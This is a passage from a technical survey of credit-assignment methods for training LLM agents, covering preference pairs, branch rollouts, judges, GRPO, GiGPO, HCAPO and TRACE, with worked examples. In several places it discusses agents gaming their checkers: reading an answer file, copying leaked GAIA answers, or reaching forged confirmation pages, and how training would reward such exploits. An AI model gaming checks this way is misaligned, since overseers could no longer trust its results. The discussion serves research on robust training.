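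The same formula explains the gambling example. When developers keep only the attempts that earned 1, a heavy loss counts the same as any other miss, so the criterion no longer matches the average return. Developers have this problem when a checker gives partial credit, as WebShop's does. Russo describes a faithful way to convert scores into successes, in which an attempt that scores 0.75 counts as a success with probability 0.75. Many developers instead keep every attempt above a threshold. In Russo's simulation of 100 actions, one action reliably scores about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often score near 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds worked better than the faithful conversion because they selected the reliable action. Very high thresholds selected volatile actions and made the agent worse.

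Russo's result is mostly about exact imitation, with no sampling error. It gives little reassurance about a task with a single success, because the theorem averages out luck, which one attempt cannot do. Imitation also can't discover actions that the agent never tries.

### Using hindsight to remove luck

A developer who knows how luck affected an attempt can correct for it. Mesnard and colleagues give the example of Alice, who plays badly in a friendly soccer game but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce Alice's mistakes, because she didn't know beforehand how good Megan was and the win looks better than expected. After the game, she knows that with such a strong teammate she should have expected to win anyway.

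Training algorithms usually make this comparison by subtracting a baseline, the expected return *V*(*s*), from the actual return. Mesnard and colleagues use *V*(*s*, Φ) instead, where Φ is information from later in the attempt. They proved that if Φ is independent of the action, given the state, the estimate remains correct on average and its average squared size is no larger than with *V*(*s*).

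In the warehouse example, Φ could be whether the stock page was working. With the page up, a lookup always succeeds and a guess succeeds 25% of the time, so the baseline is 0.625. With the page down, it is 0.125. The credit for a lookup changes as follows:

| Lookup | Credit with the ordinary baseline | Credit with the hindsight baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Page works (70%) | +0.525 | +0.375 |
| Page is down (30%) | −0.475 | −0.125 |
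| Average | +0.225 | +0.225 |

The average is the same, but the failed lookup now loses much less credit for a fault it did not cause.

The method would not work if Φ revealed the agent's action. For example, if Φ recorded whether the agent had opened the stock page, the baseline would already include the benefit of looking the answer up, and opening the page would get no credit. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train one network to extract useful information and another to predict the agent's action from it. They penalize the first network when the second predicts the action better than it could from the state alone.

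They tested the hindsight method in a simulated building where picking up a key earns nothing at first but later opens a door worth 1 point. Before reaching the door, the agent collects ten apples worth either 1 or 10 points each, depending on the episode, so chance affects the total score far more than the key does. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time, and the hindsight method learned considerably faster. On a simpler task with very little randomness, the hindsight method did worse than the standard one. The information it extracted still revealed something about the action, so the agent credited chance with results it had caused.

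### Shapley credit and the skill-or-luck test

Another approach is to replay the attempt with some actions changed. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) combines this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average change in the total when that member joins, taken over every possible order of joining. Here the members are the actions of one attempt. The method replaces a set of actions with fresh choices by the same agent, reuses the environment's original responses wherever the state and action still match, and measures how much the return changes.

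SkillLuck is a test environment built to check whether a method can distinguish skill from luck. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward, regardless of the agent's later actions. An agent that acts at random averages 0.5 on both branches, so the first action has an advantage of zero either way, even though an agent can earn 1 every time only on the skill branch.

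The Shapley calculation for a success on the skill branch, ignoring the slight discount on later rewards, goes like this:

| Actions replaced | Average return after replacement | Drop from the actual return of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Replacing the first action lowers the return by 0.25 if the last action is still the original, and has no effect if the last action has already been replaced. The first action's credit is the average, 0.125. By the same reasoning, the last action gets 0.375. On the luck branch, the last action correctly gets zero. The first gets +0.25 if the coin flip succeeds and −0.25 if it fails, which averages to zero. Even this method therefore gives the first action more credit after a single lucky success than after a skilled one, and the ranking becomes correct only over several attempts.

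Li and colleagues ran every method 50 times per condition, with 100 steps in each training attempt. Without noise added to the rewards, several older methods did as well as the Shapley method or better. With moderate noise, the Shapley method beat all of them, because most of the noise cancels when the replay reuses the same random events. In a related test where only the first of 100 actions mattered, the Shapley method succeeded in every run, while two standard methods succeeded in about 58% and 5% of runs. It used twice as many steps per attempt but needed about a quarter as many attempts.

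These were small artificial environments, and the method requires a simulator that can return to earlier states. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language agents that search for answers, changing one decision and reusing the original random draws. It reports that credit had the wrong sign in 6.9% of cases instead of 21.7%.

Better credit assignment does not protect against exploits, because all these methods use the checker's verdict as the return. Reading the answer file causes the attempt to pass, so an accurate method will give that turn positive credit. For the agent that uses the file 10% of the time, the exploit has an advantage of +0.225 by the checker's criterion. The honest lookup has an advantage of −0.025, so training would make it less likely.

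## Finding the turn that decided the outcome

The laptop attempt went wrong at a single click, on 8 GB, after five correct turns. A preference pair can target that click by comparing two single actions from the same state, with buying the preset 16 GB as the better action and selecting 8 GB as the worse one. The DPO loss then covers only these two actions, so training does not make the five earlier turns less likely. It is hard to know which turn to choose and which action is better there, because the outcome checker scores only whole attempts.

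### Playing on from every turn

The most direct way to score an action is to take it, play on to the end several times, and average the results. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, built a training method on such branch rollouts. The method, IPR for short, works as follows:

1. Train a model to imitate expert trajectories, and keep a frozen copy of it as the scorer.
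2. Follow an expert trajectory up to some turn, then let the agent choose its own action and play on to the end.
3. Have the scorer play on five times after the expert's action and five times after the agent's, and average the rewards for each.
4. Count the agent's action as a mistake if its average is lower by more than a set margin and the agent's attempt also earned less than the expert's.
5. Pair the rest of the expert's trajectory, from that turn on, with the rest of the agent's.
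6. Train on these pairs, on pairs of whole trajectories as in ETO, and on imitation of the winners, all in one loss. Then repeat with the improved agent.

IPR finds where the mistake happened, but the pairs in step 5 also include everything after it. Training therefore makes the later turns of the losing attempt less likely too, including any sensible efforts to recover.

With Llama-2-7B, IPR reached an average WebShop score of 71.3, against 67.4 for ETO and 60.2 for imitation alone. It also beat ETO by 74.7 to 72.4 in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms and by 61.3 to 57.2 on InterCodeSQL, a benchmark of database queries. The IPR and ETO scores come from each method's best round, apparently chosen on the test tasks, which inflates both. IPR's WebShop scores over five rounds were 63.6, 63.7, 68.2, 71.3 and 68.1, so stopping after two rounds would have left it behind ETO.

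The amount of computation depends heavily on the length of the task. In an attempt of 20 turns, a continuation from a typical turn lasts about 10 more turns. Five continuations from each of the 20 turns add 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 turns, or 50 times the original attempt. IPR compares two actions at every turn, which doubles the total, although a developer could reuse the expert's scores because the scorer never changes. The number of extra turns grows with the square of the task's length, so a five-turn WebShop purchase needs only about 60 when one action is scored at each turn. Short tasks like this made IPR practical for Xiong and colleagues, whose three rounds on WebShop took 5.3 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 2.5 hours for ETO.

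Even 1,000 extra turns give rough estimates. If continuations succeed with probability *p*, the standard error of an average over *N* of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With five continuations and a success rate of 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 0.22. Halving it requires four times as many continuations, or 4,000 extra turns.

Comparing two such averages is even noisier. If two actions are equally good and the scorer succeeds half the time after either one, then with five continuations each, the agent's action will look worse than the expert's by at least one success in 38% of comparisons, and by at least three in 5.5%. IPR's margin for ALFWorld is 0.5, which requires a gap of at least three successes. Its margin for WebShop is only 0.01. WebShop's partial credit makes the averages less noisy than pass-or-fail results, but 0.01 is still far smaller than the likely error.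 IPR also requires that the agent's own attempt earned less than the expert's. This removes some false alarms, but an agent can make a good choice at one turn and fail later for another reason.

Xiong and colleagues checked their estimates against a hand-built score for WebShop pages, which measures how close each page brings the agent to the right purchase. The two agreed on which action was better in up to 82% of pairs, but the check included only pairs whose averages differed by more than 0.35. The pairs used in training could differ by much less, so a larger share of them were probably in the wrong order.

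*Agent Q* (2024) distributes its runs differently, using Monte Carlo tree search. The agent proposes several actions on a web page, and the search tries the promising ones more often. The result of each run updates the average for every action that led to it. Each action's score combines this average with a language model's ranking of the proposed actions. Two actions on the same page become a preference pair if their scores differ enough. Tree search wastes fewer runs on unpromising actions than equal sampling does, but every run still has to reach the end of the task. Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024) object to tree search for agents for this reason in *From Novice to Expert*, since the turns within a run must happen one after another. On a live shopping site, each completed run could also place a real order.

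### Letting a judge or an expert decide

A process reward model scores an action without running the rest of the task. Developers can train one on the results of branch rollouts. Xiong and colleagues collected 70,000 scored actions from two Llama-2 models and trained a third model to predict the scores. When they used predicted scores instead of rollouts, IPR's WebShop score fell from 71.3 to 68.9, still above ETO's 67.4. The predicted scores also worked for training Llama-3-8B, which had produced none of the scored actions. That agent reached 70.6 with predicted scores, 72.0 with rollouts and 66.2 with ETO. Collecting the first set of scores takes a lot of computation, but developers can reuse the process reward model to train more agents in the same environment.

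The other option is to use a strong general-purpose model as the judge. Li and colleagues tested this on the agent that acts by writing code, which they had also trained with ETO. Their judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave each action a score between 0 and 1. Code correctness counted for 35% of the score, relevance to the task for 25%, progress from earlier steps for 20%, use of the available information for 15%, and quality of reasoning for 5%.

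Training on preferences from this judge at every step raised the agent's score on the text-only GAIA questions from 35.9% to 38.9%. The whole gain came from the easiest of the three levels, where the score rose from 46.2% to 53.3%. A judge can easily spot a type error in code or a click on 8 GB when the instruction specifies 16 GB. Predicting whether a sensible-looking search will find the right document is harder, and such choices probably matter more on the harder questions.

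Some methods assume the expert's action is better than the agent's. Deng and colleagues have the agent choose an action at every state in an expert trajectory, then pair it with the expert's action. They label the expert's action as preferred and the agent's as rejected, without executing the agent's action or estimating its value. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised the WebShop score from 60.1 after imitation to 66.2, compared with 64.1 for ETO. The WebShop score stopped improving after three rounds, probably because the agent's actions had become too similar to the expert's for the pairs to provide a clear contrast.

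Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, refined this approach. At each expert state, the current agent proposes four actions. The method discards any that it cannot parse and any that amount to the expert's choice, such as the same tool call with its arguments in another order. Of the rest, it takes the action to which the agent gives the highest probability, so training concentrates on mistakes the agent is likely to make. Three additions keep the training stable:

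- The agent first learns to imitate the expert, and an imitation term stays in the loss afterwards.
- The weight β shrinks with the square root of the longer action's length, so long actions don't dominate.
- Training presents the same decision in several formats, always using one format for both actions in a pair. The agent can't improve its loss just by preferring one style of tool call.

The expert comparison mattered most on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer over many turns. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 21.7% of the tasks after ordinary imitation, 23.8% after imitation with the varied formats, and 41.4% with Agentic-DPO. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that compares groups of attempts, reached a similar 40.0%. Each Agentic-DPO training step used 1.6 times the computing resources of an imitation step, compared with 13.6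 times for GRPO.

On StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool calls, most of the improvement came from varying the formats. Chen and Yuille raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score from 57.1% to 83.4% by varying the formats alone, and to 90.9% by also adding the preference pairs.

These methods never test whether the agent's action would have led to failure. If the expert opens the top laptop listing and the agent would first compare two listings, training treats the comparison as a mistake, even though both routes lead to the right laptop. The methods correct every turn where the agent differs from the expert, without finding the turn that decided the outcome, and they do this only in states the expert visited. Training doesn't help an agent that has already selected 8 GB notice and undo the mistake, unless some expert trajectory contains a similar recovery.

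### Why an early version collapsed

IPR and Agentic-DPO both use an expert's single actions without ruining the agent. In an early test by Song and colleagues, by contrast, the agent's WebShop score dropped to 8.3. They suspected that the estimates were inaccurate because each of the agent's actions got only one continuation.

The way the pairs were built also introduced a bias. The expert's action was followed by the rest of the expert's trajectory, but after the agent's action, the weaker agent had to finish the task itself. If both start with an equally good search and the agent then buys the wrong size, the agent's search is marked as worse. After imitation, the agent earned the full reward on only a third of the test tasks, so even a perfect first action could lose most comparisons with a perfect expert purchase. More continuations would not have removed this bias. IPR removes it from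 the action scores by having the same scorer finish the task after both actions.

Inaccurate labels probably don't explain the whole collapse. Deng and colleagues always treated the expert's action as the better one, without estimating any values, and their agent improved. They used half the learning rate of Song and colleagues and passed over the data once instead of three times. Song and colleagues avoided the collapse by lowering their learning rate tenfold and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5, but the training then gave no benefit either. Mixing the single-action pairs with whole-trajectory pairs gave 64.3, less than the 67.4 from whole trajectories alone.

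Likelihood displacement is another plausible cause, because two actions from the same state often share most of their text. Song and colleagues did not use an imitation term to keep the probability of the better action from falling. Later ablations support this explanation. Removing the imitation term lowered IPR's score from 71.3 to 61.8 on WebShop and from 61.3 to 31.7 on InterCodeSQL, and lowered Agentic-DPO's score on StableToolBench from 90.9% to 72.5% with the 2-billion-parameter model. Without the initial imitation stage, Agentic-DPO scored 0%, because the model's output drifted so far from the required format that the benchmark's software could not read it.

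Besides plotting the winners' probability, a developer can watch for this collapse by checking how often the agent still produces valid actions.

### Comparing branches from one state

Treating an expert's choice as the only correct answer discourages other actions that would also work. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead keep every tested action that leads to success. They restore the environment to an intermediate point in a successful trajectory and ask a large expert model for several different actions. The expert continues once from each action, and the outcome checker labels each branch as a pass or a fail.

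A passing branch beats a failing one, as in ordinary DPO. For two passing branches, the loss sets a target for their relative probability instead of declaring a winner. If the reference model gives action *j* probability π<sub>ref</sub>(*j*), its target share among the successful actions is

$$q(j)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k}\pi_{\text{ref}}(k)^{\alpha}}$$

where the sum covers the successful actions and α is normally 0.5. If two actions have shares of 80% and 20% under the reference model, their targets are 67% and 33%. The agent keeps its preferred route but becomes more willing to take the other.

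Ko and colleagues tested the branches and the new loss separately, which makes their results useful for judging pairs from a shared state. They trained a small Qwen model on two simulated environments, BabyAI, where an agent navigates rooms and moves objects, and BabaIsAI, a puzzle game in which it can change the rules:

| Training | BabyAI success | BabaIsAI success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82% | 90% |
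| DPO on pairs from separate attempts | 76% | 78% |
| DPO on branches from shared states | 84% | 94% |
| New loss on branches from shared states | 92% | 99% |

The agent did worse after training on pairs from separate attempts than after imitation, and slightly better after training on pairs that branched from the same restored state. One likely reason is that the two kinds of pairs came from different parts of the trajectory. Separate attempts usually differ early, and 79% of the pairs built from them fell in the first fifth. Of the pairs from restored states, 56% fell in the second half, where an agent might select the wrong memory option. On WebShop, ordinary DPO on the branches left the success rate at 26%, the same as after imitation, while the new loss raised it to 36%.

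Each branch gets only one run, so its label can still depend on luck. The strong expert continues the run after each action, so a branch may also pass in a way that the small agent could not manage. Like Lan and colleagues' method, this one needs an environment that can restart from a state partway through a task.

A developer who has logs but cannot restore states can still compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, did this to evaluate six web agents. They built ten websites whose software records what the agent has done and seen, such as its search settings and the product details it has opened. Two attempts with different clicks can therefore reach the same recorded state. Chung and colleagues find the last state that a success and a failure share, and sort the split by what happened next:

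- In a **wrong branch**, the two attempts take different actions and neither one finishes the task there.
- In a **delayed commit**, the successful attempt takes the final action, such as placing the order, but the failed one carries on.
- In a **premature commit**, the failed attempt takes the final action while the successful one gathers more information.

Opening the wrong item's page was the most common first wrong branch for every agent, at 33% to 79% of cases. Filters accounted for 31% of the wrong branches taken by GUI-Owl, a small agent. When they missed the right moment to finish, OpenAI's agent mostly kept opening items, while GUI-Owl mostly kept moving between pages. When agents finished too early, necessary searches made up 10% to 16% of the missing steps for small agents, but only 1% to 3% for the two strongest agents.

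This comparison requires no extra runs, but the decisive mistake may not occur at the last shared state. The failed agent might still have been able to recover after the split and then made a worse error. The categories can also suggest the wrong remedy. In the laptop example, the sound success and the failure share their state until both agents have read the specification. The successful agent then buys, and the other selects 8 GB. Chung and colleagues would call this a delayed commit, which identifies the right turn but implies that the agent should act sooner, when it needs to leave the memory option alone. Chung and colleagues did not train any agents on these splits, but a split would still be a good place to begin branch rollouts, since it narrows the search from 20 turns to one or two.

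### Critical Step Optimization

Critical Step Optimization, the method that Li and colleagues propose, combines a judge with branch rollouts. It starts from the agent's own failures and works as follows:

1. Let the agent attempt the training tasks, and keep the failed trajectories.
2. At every turn of a failure, have a stronger model propose five alternative actions.
3. Have a judge score the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. Select the turn if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
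4. Take each alternative that scored above 0.65 and let the agent itself play on to the end.
5. If the attempt now passes, pair the alternative with the original action.
6. Train on these pairs with DPO, collect new failures from the improved agent, and repeat for up to two rounds.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as both the judge and the model proposing alternatives. The agent itself finishes the attempt in step 4, which ensures that it can use the better action. If an alternative depends on a follow-up that only the stronger model could manage, the attempt will probably fail and the method will discard it.

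The methods differ in where they look and in what they accept as evidence:

| Method | States come from | What makes an action better | Who plays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | Expert trajectories | Higher average reward | Frozen copy of the agent, five times |
| Judge at every step | The agent's attempts | Higher score from the judge | Nobody |
| Agentic-DPO | Expert trajectories | The expert chose it | Nobody |
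| Direct Diversity Optimization | Successful trajectories | Its branch passed | Expert model, once |
| Critical Step Optimization | The agent's failures | The judge approved it and its branch passed | The agent, once |

On the 103 text-only GAIA questions, the agent scored 49.5% after Critical Step Optimization, up from 35.9%. IPR reached 44.6%, while ETO and using the judge at every step both reached 38.9%. On XBench-DeepSearch, the set of 100 web research tasks, the agent's score rose from 23% to 29%, compared with 24% for IPR. Critical Step Optimization kept its gains in a third round, unlike ETO. On the easiest GAIA questions, the agent reached 61.5% after two rounds and stayed there.

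Li and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method:

| Version | GAIA score | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.5% | 671 |
| No judge, every alternative tested by playing on | 48.5% | 1,967 |
| Judge only, no playing on | 43.6% | 4,126 |
| Both actions from the stronger model | 46.6% | Not reported |
| Both actions from the agent | 42.7% | Not reported |

Verifying a turn by playing on to the end appears to matter more than the judge's selection. Removing the judge reduced the number of correct answers by about one, while removing the verification reduced it by about six. The judge mainly saves runs. Half of the improvement depended on learning from the stronger model's actions. When the agent supplied both actions itself, its score rose by 6.8 points instead of 13.6.

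The number of alternatives made a moderate difference. Three alternatives gave 46.6%, and seven did no better than five. Replacing Claude with the open model Qwen3-235B lowered the result on the easiest questions from 61.5% to 56.4%, which was still well above the starting 46.2%. Changing the judge's limits to 0.50 and 0.60 lowered the overall score by one point. Li and colleagues call these limits tighter and report slightly fewer selected turns, but under their own rule the new limits are looser and should result in more selected turns.

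Li and colleagues report that one round of data collection for Critical Step Optimization used about 168 million tokens beyond the agent's own attempts. Scoring every step with the judge alone used about 141 million, so the reported increase is only 19%. Collecting expert trajectories for ETO used about 212 million. But the 168 million covers only the judge's scoring and the branch rollouts. It leaves out the five alternatives that the stronger model writes at every turn of every failure, which could be a large share of the tokens used. The comparison also omits IPR, so it doesn't show how many tokens the method saves over repeated continuations.

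### Did the chosen turns matter?

Critical Step Optimization leads IPR by only about five questions out of 103, with 51 correct (49.5%) against about 46 (44.6%). Suppose the two trained agents disagreed on 25 questions, with Critical Step Optimization right on 15 and IPR right on 10. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 42% of the time. Critical Step Optimization also leads by five questions on XBench-DeepSearch. With a similar rate of disagreement there, a combined lead of ten questions out of 203 would still arise by chance about 20% of the time. Li and colleagues averaged over three runs, which reduces the noise from the agent and the web but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

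The gain over the starting agent is more convincing, because the trained agent answered 14 more GAIA questions correctly. If the two agents disagreed on 30 questions, with the trained agent right on 22 and the starting agent on the other 8, a split that uneven would have a 1.6% probability of happening by chance.

The comparison may also not have used the full version of IPR. Li and colleagues describe their IPR baseline as pairing steps from successful trajectories with corresponding steps from failures. They don't mention repeated continuations there, though they later credit the continuations for IPR's steady improvement. If they left the continuations out, the five-question lead is over a simpler method than full IPR.

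A more basic question is whether the method finds decisive turns at all. It calls a turn critical if a new action there turns a failure into a success. But when an agent sometimes succeeds anyway, simply trying again from the same point can do this. Suppose the chosen turn makes no difference and every continuation has a 30% chance of success. The probability that at least one of five alternatives passes is then

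$$1-0.7^5=0.83$$

So 83% of such turns would look critical, as long as the judge approved all five alternatives. With only two approved, 51% would.

This also favors pairs from tasks that the agent can nearly do. If the agent succeeds half the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five irrelevant changes would pass, compared with 23% if it succeeds 5% of the time. Many verified turns could therefore come from attempts where the agent was merely unlucky. Ko and colleagues give an idea of how often a single action is decisive. In BabyAI, they replaced one action in each successful trajectory with a different valid one and let the same agent continue. The agent still succeeded in 70% to 75% of cases, depending on how they had trained it.

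Li and colleagues write that their method needs supervision at only 16% of trajectory steps, but the ablation they cite lists numbers of pairs and gives no total number of steps. The 16% is probably the share of the judge's selections that survived the branch rollouts, because 671 is 16.3% of 4,126, the number of pairs the judge selected without verification. The share of all turns would be lower, since the 4,126 pairs exclude the turns the judge did not select.

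If each of those pairs represents one branch, about one branch in six passed. At that rate, five tries would produce at least one success 58% of the time, even at a turn that made no difference. But a low pass rate would not prove the successful alternatives were better, because the original actions might have passed just as often if the agent had retried them.

Replaying the original action would test this, but the published procedure doesn't include that step. It tries alternatives up to five times but has only one result for the original action, from the failed trajectory. Suppose the agent returned to the same state five times, each time repeating the original action and playing on. If the choice at that turn didn't matter and the agent succeeded 30% of the time from that state, at least one of the five replays would succeed in 83% of cases, showing that the turn had been wrongly identified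 as decisive.

The alternative needs fresh runs too. The method selected it because it passed, so counting that pass again would exaggerate its value. Suppose the developer runs each action five more times and keeps the pair only if the alternative passes at least four more times than the original. If both actions had a 30% success rate, the developer would keep the pair only about 0.6% of the time. The test would also reject many useful pairs, so a developer with few pairs might accept a smaller gap or run more continuations.

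The extra computation is modest because the developer only has to test turns where an alternative has already passed. For 671 pairs, ten continuations of 10 turns each would take about 67,000 turns, as many as scoring every turn of 67 20-turn attempts with five continuations of the same length per turn.

Pairs that fail this test may still be useful, because even at an irrelevant turn, training teaches the agent to act more like the stronger model. This could explain part of the gain, and it is consistent with the smaller improvement when the agent supplied both actions. Li and colleagues could separate the effect of imitating the stronger model from the effect of finding decisive turns by training on 671 randomly chosen alternatives from the stronger model. Their version without verification does not separate the two effects, because it has about six times as many pairs.

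An exploit would pass even the replay test. Li and colleagues tell their judge that answers in copies of the GAIA dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, are often wrong. They instruct it to mark down actions that copy these answers without checking them. Evidently, they had either seen agents look up a benchmark's answers online or expected them to. If such an answer is correct, branch rollouts would rightly identify the lookup as the turn that decided the outcome.

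## Giving credit turn by turn in online reinforcement learning

Stored preference pairs go out of date because they contain the mistakes of the agent that produced them, and after a round or two of training the agent makes different ones. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by collecting new attempts before every update, and it doesn't need an expert. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that correctly answered 7.2% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents. Online training with a reward for the final answer alone raised this to 30.0%.

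Online training requires more computation and a suitable environment. Chen and Yuille's online run on τ-bench used about eight times as much computation per step as training on their preference pairs and did no better. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) adds that resetting a sandbox can take from seconds to minutes, and that training attempts can modify real files or post to real websites. Online training therefore suits a simulated shop that resets quickly and has a checker the developer has already tested, while stored preference pairs are safer for a live shop.

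### One advantage for the whole attempt

Most of this work builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Older methods train a second network to predict the value of each state, which takes a lot of memory. GRPO instead lets the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average:

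$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here *R*<sub>i</sub> is the reward of attempt *i*, and the other two symbols are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token the agent wrote in attempt *i* gets the advantage *A*<sub>i</sub>. Training then maximizes the average over all these tokens of

$$\min\left(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right)$$

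where ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempts. The clipping removes the incentive to move a probability far on the evidence of one batch.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every turn in a successful attempt then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and every turn in a failed one gets −0.58, whatever the agent did in that turn. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups.

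### Comparing turns taken from the same page

GiGPO, short for group-in-group policy optimization, adds a comparison within the group. Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced it in 2025. It collects all the turns at which the agent saw an identical observation, such as the same web page, and compares what followed:

$$A^{S}_t=\frac{g_t-\bar g}{\sigma_g}$$

The return *g*<sub>t</sub> is the reward the attempt earned from turn *t* onwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The mean and standard deviation cover only the turns that share the same observation. GiGPO multiplies this step-level credit by a fixed weight and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

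Let the eight attempts be at the laptop task. All of them search, filter for 16 GB and sort by price. Four then buy a more expensive laptop and fail. The other four open the top listing and read the specification, after which two buy with 16 GB and pass, while two select 8 GB, buy and fail. The table adds up the credit over all the attempts that took the same action on the same page, ignoring the discount on later rewards:

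| Action | Passes and fails | GRPO credit | Step-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, filter or sort | 2 and 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the top listing | 2 and 2 | +2.31 | +2.31 |
| Open a more expensive listing | 0 and 4 | −2.31 | −2.31 |
| Read the specification | 2 and 2 | +2.31 | 0 |
| Buy with 16 GB | 2 and 0 | +3.46 | +2.00 |
| Select 8 GB | 0 and 2 | −1.15 | −2.00 |
| Buy with 8 GB | 0 and 2 | −1.15 | 0 |

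GRPO gives selecting 8 GB and buying the same penalty, although the order was already wrong when the agent bought it. Step-level credit puts the whole penalty on the selection. It also stops rewarding the agent for reading the specification, which every attempt that reached that page did.

Step-level credit still depends on comparing results. A failed attempt with no reward has a return of zero at every turn, which can't exceed its group's average, so none of its turns can earn positive step-level credit. The two attempts that opened the right listing and then failed each get −0.58 for opening it. The action earns positive credit overall only because two successful attempts also opened the listing.

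GiGPO also depends on finding matching pages, and a match can be misleading if the agents arrived with different items in their carts. A later method, HGPO, compares the preceding turns as well. Tao and colleagues found that GiGPO did worse than GRPO on search tasks. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored 27.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, against 30.0% for GRPO. This may be because two agents seldom see exactly the same results in long searches.

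### Judging turns with the outcome in view

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid the need for matching pages. Their method, HCAPO, asks how much more likely an action becomes once the outcome is known. For an attempt that succeeded, the exact measure is

$$\rho=\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

The second step is Bayes' rule, and the same ratio appears in Russo's formula for imitating successes. In the warehouse example, it is 1.47 for looking the answer up and 0.53 for guessing. HCAPO estimates it as follows:

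1. Add the successful final state to the model's prompt.
2. Have the model compute how probable each action it took now looks, averaged per token. This requires no new text, so it is quick.
3. Divide each probability by the average over all the turns in the attempt, and keep the result within fixed limits.
4. Multiply by the discounted reward, standardize over the group, and add a weighted share to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, replace negative values with zero.

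Step 3 departs from the exact ratio because it divides an action's hindsight probability by the average across turns instead of by the action's own probability without hindsight. Suppose an attempt has two turns. Clicking "Buy" has a probability of 0.95 with or without hindsight, while hindsight raises the probability of an unusual search from 0.3 to 0.6. The exact ratios are 1 for the click and 2 for the search, so the search deserves more credit. HCAPO divides the two hindsight probabilities by their average, 0.775, and gets 1.23 for the click and 0.77 for the search. Routine actions can therefore get credit that unusual ones should receive.

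Zhang's survey objects more generally that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from a real contribution. It does not separate exploits from real contributions either. If an attempt ended on a forged confirmation page, typing in that page's address would probably look more likely in hindsight, so the exploit would earn extra credit.

HCAPO also does little for failed attempts. When the final reward is zero, the product in step 4 is zero at every turn, for the good search as well as the click on 8 GB. HCAPO helps by separating useful turns from wasted ones in successful attempts. On WebShop, the average attempt settled at about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, and the extra scoring took about 8.3% of the training time.

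### Crediting each tool call for progress

TRACE can give credit to turns in a failed attempt, provided that the task has a short answer known to the developer. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable the correct answer now is. Let ℓ<sub>k</sub> be the average log-probability per token of that answer after *k* calls. The remaining gap and the credit for the next call are

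$$d_k=-\ell_k+0.1,\qquad \delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap earns log 2, or 0.69, and one that leaves it unchanged earns zero. Because the credit depends on a ratio, the same drop in −ℓ earns more when the gap is small. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.41, while a fall from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. The credits over an attempt add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so an agent cannot raise the total by adding pointless searches.

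The value of a good search often becomes clear only when the agent opens one of the results. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of the credit for that call and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If a search changes nothing, opening a document halves the gap, and the next two calls add nothing, the search gets 0.23 and the opening gets 0.28. The 4-billion-parameter agent scored 30.0% on BrowseComp-Plus without this turn credit. It scored 34.7% and 35.6% with moderate averaging windows, but 28.9% with the longest window tested, probably because calls were credited for unrelated later progress.

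Tao and colleagues add a fifth of the turn credit to the GRPO advantage, and turns near the end also receive a share of the outcome. In a group with two successes out of eight, opening the useful document early in a failed attempt would get an advantage of −0.58 + 0.2 × 0.28 = −0.52. The turn credit reduces the penalty for useful work but does not cancel it. The best weight is uncertain because the paper's ablation lists coefficients of 1 and above, apparently on another scale.

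The method does not carry over directly to the laptop purchase, where the result is an order in a database. It is also vulnerable to leaked answers, because a call that opened a page with the benchmark's reference answers would close most of the gap at once and earn more reward than any legitimate search. Training on a fixed document collection, as Tao and colleagues did, limits that risk, but the collection could still contain such a page.

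### Mixing the two levels

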